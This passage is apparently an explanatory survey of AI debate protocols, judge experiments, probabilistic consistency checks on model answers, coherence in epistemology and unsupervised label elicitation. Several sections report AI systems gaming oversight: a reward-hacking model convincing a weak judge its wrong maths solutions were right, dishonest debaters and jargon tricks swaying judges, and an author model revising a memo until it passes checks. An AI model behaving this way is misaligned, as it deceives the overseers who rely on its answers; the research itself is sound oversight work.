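The prover earns a first reward if the estimator's opening probability favours the prover's answer. In each round, the protocol also compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses. In the final round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for the claim with the judge's answer instead.

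With the hundred subclaims, the estimator rates the conclusion false and assigns each subclaim a 99% probability of being true, because exactly one is false and it could be any of them. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. If the prover challenges the 99% on one subclaim as too low, it gains one percentage point in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 99 points in the other. Its average gain is therefore zero, even though the estimator did not have to find the false subclaim.

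An honest prover could also lose because of the same probabilities. If all hundred subclaims are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same answers, the prover can correctly object to any of them, but again gains only one point. To prevent this, the protocol requires steps to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the conclusion's probability only slightly. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small.

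For example, suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug find, and two-thirds of them find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all of a hundred subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each is enough to make it certainly false, so ρ is 100.

Stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover can eventually recover what it lost to a dishonest estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

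- If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, honesty earns it at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does.
- For any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly.

A prover trained to maximise its reward should therefore learn to answer correctly. The second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so instability makes the protocol reject some true conclusions but doesn't help a dishonest prover.

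The guarantee about dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular memo. The bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so a step with a hundred subclaims is infeasible. The proof shows that a good estimator exists using a procedure that requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find one another way.

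### The October 2026 protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The defender splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic, which doesn't estimate probabilities for the subclaims, first calculates ρ for this step. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it until the judge can decide.

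Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, and that the majority should decide. If most of the papers don't actually support it, at least 17 of those 66 were miscounted, so a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of catching a false subclaim. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one miscounted paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

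For other kinds of argument, a standard optimisation method determines how likely the critic should be to pick each subclaim. If the conclusion is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. The chance that the critic is still examining a false claim after d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the models may have to repeat the debate many times.

The new guarantee applies to each question instead of to an average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the earlier estimator had to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

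The protocol doesn't help with the argument that has a hundred subclaims. If the limit on ρ is below 100, the defender loses even when every subclaim is true. If the limit is 100, the critic again has a 1% chance of picking the false subclaim. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 300 debates, and a judge could check all hundred subclaims in less time. Splitting the subclaims into pairs doesn't help either, because each step then has a ρ of only 2, but over seven rounds this compounds to 2⁷, or 128.

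Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can consult humans only by asking for verdicts on individual claims. Any such protocol needs a number of verdicts at least proportional to ρᵈ.

### Are conceptual arguments stable?

A judge can roughly estimate ρ by counting the premises a step needs. If a step needs eight, the number in a typical GAAR reconstruction, ρ is at least 8, because an error in any one of them is enough to break the step. If each of those eight needs eight more, ρ for the whole argument is at least 64.

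Additional reasons help less than one might expect. In the memo's alternative case for a new water supply, the reason about population growth has three necessary premises and a ρ of 3 on its own. Adding the reason about the closing well leaves ρ at 3, because the definition of ρ allows both reasons to be wrong at once, as they would be if their shared assumption about water use were false.

Short conceptual arguments, such as the two-premise argument about Aunt Dahlia, are therefore probably stable enough. Arguments that give many simple reasons but need only some of them are probably stable too. Long chains in which every step is necessary are more worrying, and philosophers and policy analysts write many of them.

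Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the most delicate arguments may be mathematical ones, which a proof checker could handle separately. Conceptual arguments can be just as delicate, but no proof checker can confirm that a premise about ethics or future electricity prices is true. We should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on a hundred imprecise human judgements all being correct, so rejecting it is often reasonable, although some good arguments will be rejected too. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are short or robust enough.

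Stability also doesn't protect against a judge who gets the last question wrong. In these theories, human answers to the simplest claims define what is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that when models learn from a judge's verdicts, a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers. A judge of conceptual arguments will surely make some mistakes about which premises are plausible.

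### Experiments with human and model judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. In many versions, the judge can ask the model questions. The model often has to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases.

In the best-known experiments of 2023 and 2024, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did, and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) attribute many of the human judges' errors under consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

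In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from finding evidence for the judge, not from helping the judge assess it. Finding evidence would still help someone who doesn't have time to read a forty-page memo.

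*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. People and models chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, then chose again after a debate or a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
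|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |

People's accuracy clearly improved after a debate but not after a consultancy. However, the debate group happened to start ten points lower, and its final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several people who had read the debate raised accuracy to 65%, but letting groups discuss their verdicts didn't help.

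Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) that rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon moved people's verdicts about nine percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested model judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, either alone as a consultant or in a debate, where another copy of the model also said whether it agreed and why. The consultant never had to defend an assigned answer, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, which is out of 100 and averages F1 on correct and wrong answers.

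| Debater and judge | Task | Change compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarised its objection. With gpt-oss, judges without a critic did their own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, compared with only 16% to 31% for judges with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use debate could first test whether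 the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique may be enough when the judge can see everything relevant. A reply could matter more in a long memo, where the defender may be able to cite an exception on another page.

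### The trouble with known answers

The 2026 experiments used questions about scientific facts, detective stories, programming problems and logic puzzles, and the researchers knew the answers to all of them. Questions about free will or AI safety strategy don't have known answers. A good critic of a program can also give an input that makes it fail, which the judge can work through, but a critic of the memo's electricity assumption can't offer anything as decisive.

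Researchers need known answers to tell whether a model has fooled the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model for convincing a weaker judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The reward did not depend on the correct answers, but without them the rising approval would have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

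This is a good reason to start with such tasks, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to conceptual questions. Elasky and colleagues call that a hypothesis and leave it to future work. One reason to doubt it is that extended reasoning barely helped models rate conceptual critiques in 2025, even though it had helped them greatly in mathematics.

Researchers could narrow the gap by running debates over memos in which they have planted contradictions and duplicated options, so that they know the right verdict. For unargued assumptions, they could compare the judge's verdicts after a debate with expert ratings of the same objections. The experts may also be wrong, but the comparison would show whether debate moves a weaker judge towards the experts' view or towards the position argued by the more persuasive model.

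## What consistency says about truth

Even if a checker found every contradiction in the desalination memo and never raised a false alarm, the judge would still have to work out what its report means for the decision, because the city wants to know whether to build the plant.

### When an argument fails, and when it passes

If several claims conflict, at least one is false, but the conflict doesn't show which. Suppose the judge thought that the budget, the plant's price and the pipeline's price were each 95% likely to be right, independently of one another. Once the judge learns that all three can't be right, the probability of each falls to 65%. With ten such claims, the probability of each would fall only to 88%, so a conflict among more claims is weaker evidence against any one of them.

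The conclusion, claim 7, may also be true. It holds whether the memo understated the budget by $50 million or overstated one of the prices by that much, because the plant would still cost at most $900 million over thirty years, less than the $1,020 million for higher tariffs. The city may still be unable to pay for the plant.

A consistent set of claims can still be entirely false. For example, a $600 million budget covers a $350 million plant and a $200 million pipeline, but all three figures could be wrong. The author model could also make the original memo pass a consistency check by changing the budget to $450 million, without finding out the city's actual budget.

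### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives a reason to think that even a careful author can reasonably believe a set of claims that can't all be true. In its example, an author believes every statement in their new book. Because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but if every statement in the book is true, the one in the preface is false.

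If a book makes 200 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The author should expect two errors, and a preface saying that the book contains at least one error is about 87% likely to be right.

If the 200 claims are consistent and none follows from the others, they and the preface form a minimal conflict with 201 members. A perfect search for contradictions would find this conflict, but deleting the preface to resolve it would only remove a statement that is probably true.

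Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even if the whole set isn't. He admits the unwelcome implication that the author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) goes further and accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, then sets out criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them. Another response is to replace belief with degrees of confidence. Someone can consistently be 99% confident in each claim and 87% confident that at least one is false.

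Whether a contradiction is a defect depends largely on how many claims it takes to produce it. The chance that at least one claim in a set is false is at most the sum of each claim's chance of being false. In an inconsistent set, at least one claim is certainly false, so those chances must add up to at least 100%. Three conflicting claims therefore can't all be more than two-thirds likely, and nobody should assert all three of the memo's budget claims with confidence. If every claim is 99% likely, it takes at least a hundred of them to produce a contradiction.

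The preface also matters less to an argument that uses only a few of the book's claims. If a conclusion depends on eight premises, each 99% likely, the chance that all eight are true is at least 92%. If it depends on all 200 and they are independent, the chance is 13%. This is why Makinson's later paper treats the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" as unreliable in uncertain reasoning, though it is always valid in ordinary logic.

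### Coherence as evidence

Many people find an argument convincing because its parts support one another, which takes more than consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of them entails another, but each is more likely if the others are true.

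Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The standard objection is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly without having any connection to the world. Other, incompatible sets may fit together just as well.

Laurence BonJour defended coherentism in 1985 with an example from C. I. Lewis, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. They could have told so many false stories that their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence unless the story were true. Lewis thought this worked only if each witness had some credibility to begin with, but BonJour thought independence was enough.

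Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely suspects, one of whom is John. A weak witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names an innocent suspect at random.

| Who names John | Probability that John did it |
|---|---|
| One weak witness | 10% |
| Two weak witnesses, independently | 92.5% |
| Two weak witnesses, the second copying the first | 10% |
| Two people who each pick a name at random | 0.1% |

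Agreement between the two people in the last row is just as surprising as BonJour's argument requires, but it leaves the probability at 1 in 1,000. Michael Huemer argued this point against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. If a report on its own doesn't change the probability of a claim, the report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If two such reports are also independent, we can multiply their probabilities, so the pair is equally likely either way and doesn't change the probability of the claim.

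BonJour gradually moved away from his original position. Some philosophers still defend it by rejecting the proof's premises. Huemer himself later proposed a different definition of independence, under which two reports that are worthless separately can together be evidence. But in his 2006 review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, he conceded that it was no clearer how a coherentist could justify this assumption than the ones it would replace.

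Even when sources are independent and fairly reliable, more coherence doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims, each claim reported by a separate source. They measure a source's reliability by how much more likely it is to report a claim if the claim is true than if it is false.

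| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: no claim false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports twice as likely if true | 17% | 15% |
| All true, after reports ten times as likely if true | 61% | 65% |

The last two rows show the share of the total that belongs to "no claim false" after the chance of each number of errors is divided by 2 (or 10) once per error. With very reliable sources, two or more errors become so unlikely that the chance of a single error decides the comparison, and Set B does better. With weaker sources, Set B's 70% chance of two errors still matters, and Set A does better.

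Whichever of two sets we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think the most doubtful assumption is that we can always rank two sets by coherence. Olsson proved a related result in his 2005 book, using two witnesses who report the same thing. He let the prior probability of their report vary, while Bovens and Hartmann held fixed the prior probability that all the claims are true.

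Coherence can still be useful despite both results. According to Olsson's Stanford entry, in simulations by Staffan Angere the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, under almost all the established measures. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere 2008) accordingly studies these measures as rules of thumb. But they are meant for combining reports from different sources, so they may not apply to a memo, which has one author.

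### Why the memo counts as one witness

In his review, Huemer objects that Olsson measures coherence only by the content of the reports and ignores who makes them. Five different witnesses telling the same improbable story would be impressive, but one witness repeating it five times adds nothing. Bovens and Hartmann likewise exclude sources that act in unison, because they can't be told apart from a single source.

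The memo is much more like the single witness. The author model writes page 30 with page 6 in its context, and a competent writer makes a new page fit the earlier ones. If page 6 overstates population growth, the water demand on page 12 and the size of the plant on page 20 will probably be based on the same wrong figure. The three pages would agree whether or not the figure was right, so their agreement is hardly evidence for it. Olsson raises a similar problem for memory, where someone who misremembers one event becomes more likely to "remember" others that fit it.

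Asking a fresh copy of the model about population growth removes the influence of page 6, but the copy has the same training and may have learned the same mistake. Agreement between two copies is therefore better evidence than agreement between two pages, but not as good as agreement between two separate surveys of the city's population.

### Questions in separate prompts

Separate copies are more useful for finding disagreements. A tester asks each copy for a probability, without showing it the other questions, then checks the answers against the rules of probability. P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B given A) is the probability of B if A is true.

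| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

Someone who bets at probabilities that break these rules can lose money whatever happens. Suppose one copy of the model gives a 40% chance that the plant will open by 2032, and another gives a 55% chance that it will open by then within budget. This breaks the conjunction rule. A trader buys a ticket from the model for $40 that pays $100 if the plant opens by 2032, and sells the model a ticket for $55 that pays $100 if the plant opens by then within budget. The trader starts with a gain of $15.

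| What happens | Trader receives | Trader pays | Trader's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens by 2032, within budget | $100 | $100 | $15 |
| Opens by 2032, over budget | $100 | $0 | $115 |
| Doesn't open by 2032 | $0 | $0 | $15 |

The model loses at least $15. At least one of its two probabilities must be wrong, but the bets don't show which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran early tests of this kind on models that are now obsolete. They counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo strongly violated the negation rule in 53% of cases and GPT-4 in 11%. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which links P(A given B) to P(B given A), with strong violations in 59% of cases compared with 69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite,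 its strong violations of the negation rule fell to 3%, but its answers to paraphrased questions became slightly less consistent.

Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, failed some consistency checks when tested. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, yet it changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Large errors like this were rare. A failed check therefore proves that a model has made a mistake, but the model may still be very good at the task overall.

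### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Forecasting allows a direct comparison of consistency and accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten consistency rules on questions from prediction markets and on questions generated from news articles. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. On the market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation tests, where the threshold for failure was equivalent to giving two opposite outcomes probabilities of 50% and 60%.

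The researchers then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
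| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Some of the relationship probably reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The group tested few kinds of forecaster and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

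Paleka and colleagues built a forecasting program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its answers to fit one of the consistency rules. This reduced violations of that rule, but it didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate or more consistent with the other rules.

A forecaster can satisfy the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules by answering 50% to every question. That forecaster would break the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional rule was a better guide to accuracy. A tester should therefore include rules that an uninformative answer can't satisfy.

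Consistent preferences can be just as uninformative. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked models to compare summaries two at a time. Preferences are transitive if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The preferences of Mistral-7B, a small model, were transitive in 95% of groups of five summaries, but they matched human judgements only 64% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The model also often changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, which a test of transitivity alone would miss.

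### ACCoRD and conceptual questions

ACCoRD, the consistency test in Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies these rules to conceptual questions. Separate copies of a model give probabilities or rank options. Models generated nearly 14,000 sets of questions, each with one of 18 types of constraint that the answers should satisfy, and an automated process screened them. Only the 567 constraints that the researchers checked and approved themselves count towards a model's score.

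The human check matters because a faulty constraint would penalise a model for a correct answer. For instance, two versions of a question about free will might look like paraphrases but use "free" in different senses.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation* that tests based on known answers mix up consistency with the ability to solve the task. ACCoRD avoids this because it has no answer key and measures only whether the answers fit together. A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and even the best models were well below that in August 2026.

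Cooper and colleagues conclude that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, we can't by default trust its reasoning about them, and that if it is inconsistent on conceptual questions in general, its conceptual reasoning is probably poor. A high consistency score doesn't show that a model reasons well, because a model could satisfy every constraint with a coherent but badly mistaken view of ethics.

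The scores also describe the author model rather than the memo, so a high-scoring model can still lose track of a budget over forty pages, and a low-scoring one can write a memo without contradictions. To check the memo itself, a tester could ask separate copies of the model about the memo's claims. Suppose one copy gives a 70% chance that all the premises are true, and another gives a 50% chance that the conclusion is true. If the premises entail the conclusion, these answers break the consequence rule, and the judge should look more closely at that step.

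Even then, the memo could be right and the model's answers wrong. The memo might include a calculation that the copies weren't given, or the author model might have been following an instruction to make the best case for the plant. If all the copies predict with high confidence that electricity will stay cheap, their answers will be consistent, but the assumption will be as doubtful as before.

### How much a pass is worth

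The value of a pass depends on how often bad arguments also pass. Here, a sound argument is one whose premises are true and support its conclusion well, which is a slightly looser sense than before. To use invented figures, suppose the judge thinks the memo has a 50% chance of being sound. Suppose also that 80% of sound arguments pass the checks, while the rest fail because of false alarms, and that 50% of unsound arguments pass.

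Out of 200 such memos, 100 are sound, and 80 of those pass. Of the 100 unsound ones, 50 pass. So 80 of the 130 memos that pass are sound, and a pass raises the probability that a memo is sound from 50% to about 62%. Of the 70 that fail, 20 are sound, so a failure lowers it to about 29%.

| Probability of soundness before the check | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 4% |
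| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 90% | 94% | 78% |

Failing these checks is stronger evidence than passing them, because many unsound arguments contain nothing the checks can detect. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so the plant might still be the right choice even if the argument for it fails.

Passing a second check with the same rates would raise the probability from 62% to 72%, but only if the two checks make independent errors.

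A pass is much weaker evidence that the memo is sound if the author model can keep revising it until it passes. Suppose the model gets five attempts, each with the same independent chance of passing, and its revisions remove contradictions without making an unsound argument sound. Almost every sound memo will pass eventually, but so will 97% of the unsound ones. If the judge sees only the final version, a pass raises the probability that the memo is sound from 50% to only 51%.

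## Training models on the results of the checks

A check on the desalination memo can serve three purposes. The city could ask the author model for several memos and discard those that fail. It could also give the checker's report to a judge, who looks up the passages and decides which faults are real. Or the author model's developer could use the result as a training reward, which would make the model more likely to write whatever passes.

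A check needs to be most reliable when its results are used as a training reward. A filter doesn't change the model that wrote the argument, so a rare trick for passing stays rare. A judge can dismiss a false alarm or notice that a memo passed only because it claims very little. But during training, a model makes many thousands of attempts and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, whether that is better reasoning or a trick. False alarms also do lasting damage. If the checker keeps objecting when a general claim on page 8 has an exception on page 31, the model may learn to leave out exceptions.

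Developers can also use a check less directly, to select the labels or examples that a model learns from. This gives the model less opportunity to exploit flaws in the check, because it imitates fixed examples instead of searching for ways to pass.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Developers often train a model to judge statements on examples that people have labelled true or false. When people can't judge the statements reliably, developers need another source of labels or a method that works without them. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It records a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for the same claim followed by "yes" and by "no". It then looks for a way to score the activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores.

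Other properties besides truth fit that description. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that if the prompt mentions a character's opinion, CCS may detect whether the character would agree. This property also fits the description, because the character agrees with exactly one of the two versions.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a second requirement. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, to search for a set of labels that fit together. The score of a set of labels is:

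score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, ICM shows the model all the examples but one, with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the remaining example's label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The weight α starts at 50.

Suppose there are four statements to label true or false: "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it", and the reverse of each. Only four of the 16 possible labellings make exactly one statement in each pair true. Of those four, mutual predictability favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are each more harmless, because a model that has seen one of these judgements can easily predict the other.

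Trying every set of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, preferably one with a logical link to those that already have labels. It may also return to an earlier example.
3. It chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
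4. If this causes a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept the change, but this becomes less likely with larger drops and as the search goes on.

Step 4 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is small. With α at 50, a contradiction lowers the score about as much as a drop of a few percent in the probability of one label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in place.

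They then trained Llama models on the labels. The table shows the accuracy of these models and of CCS, which they ran on the same benchmarks.

| Task | CCS | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark's answers) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark's answers) |
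| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators) |

In another test, people were right 60% of the time when asked which of two blog posts a man had written. With ICM's labels as examples in its prompt, the model was right about 80% of the time, roughly the same as with the correct labels. Relying on human labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

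Wen's group also used ICM to supply a reward for open-ended writing. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the group used the labels to train a reward model, which scores replies. The group then trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 on 250,000 tasks, using the scores as the reward. A separate reward model from Anthropic scored the resulting assistant about as high on average as one trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming.

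This is encouraging, but the consistency was between judgements about different replies, not between the claims within a reply. An assistant could have earned a high score for a reply that contradicted itself, if the reward model didn't detect the contradiction. The logical rules were also very simple, and nothing in the experiment resembled adding up a budget over forty pages. One rule was that if reply A is better than reply B, B can't be better than A.

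### What ICM can't find

ICM can only bring out concepts that the pretrained model already has and readily applies to the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They had ICM label which poem was better without revealing this preference, and it did no better than guessing. "Sound policy argument" is a more natural concept, but a pretrained model may associate it more with confident, professional prose than with premises that support the conclusion.

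Later work makes ICM's results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried methods that need less compute on the same datasets. The best one used the model's own predictions as examples in the next prompt and fixed contradictions between rounds. Training on its labels produced 91% to 99% of the improvement from training on correct labels.

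However, this near-parity depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten more percentage points. The methods that didn't use correct labels improved much less, and some fell almost to chance. A large set of correct labels probably teaches the model something new, whereas labels the model produces can only bring out what it has already learned. The group didn't test ICM at the larger size.

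They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Someone who knew the right answers could have stopped at the peak, but the method is for cases where nobody knows them. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also used the benchmark's answers. It required two answers to have the same label whenever both were true or both were false. So if the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could give it the right label for others it was unsure about. This may have inflated the 90.9% in the table.

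Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several related methods under harder conditions. They included one of the substitutes for ICM that take less compute, but not ICM itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

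A third test mixed mathematics solutions with normative political claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give confident judgments on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the politics, but every method's judgments were about equally confident on both. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, but a policy memo that adds up construction costs and recommends who should pay them mixes the same two kinds of claim.

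### Coherence as a prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of why labels that fit together should be accurate. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set. The probability of the whole set is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

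In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone puts on burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries (also 35% to 30%), so choosing each sauce separately would favour mustard and ketchup. But the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both, because 30% of people choose it and only 17.5% combine mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. ICM's measure is very similar, except that it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

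A coherent set of answers also has a short description. With an efficient code based on the model's probabilities, the mayonnaise pair takes about 1.7 bits and the mustard and ketchup pair about 2.5. This links coherence to a standard result about overfitting, which happens when answers match the known examples by luck. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, and a candidate set of answers takes L bits to describe. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on the known ones by at most:

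√((2L + 5.8) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers, that is 15 percentage points for a 20-bit set but 45 points for a 200-bit one.

The number of bits depends on the prior, the model that supplies the probabilities. If the correct answers are improbable under that model, they take many bits and the guarantee is weak. Qiu and colleagues prove that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the prior is closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is usually the best prior available. The proof covers only the worst case, and the group has not compared coherence with other ways to prevent overfitting.

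The theorem also assumes that some answers are already known. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimising coherence alone can work just as well if the model has already learned from enough correct examples.

We don't know whether the condition holds for conceptual questions. A pretrained model approximates what people write, and in mathematics most of that is correct. But if nearly everyone who writes about an ethical question makes the same mistake, the mistake takes far fewer bits to encode than the correction. The group replies that false belief systems tend to conflict with the rest of a model's training data, and that stronger reasoners will find more of these conflicts. That is plausible for a conspiracy theory, but less so for an error that fits with everything else people believe.

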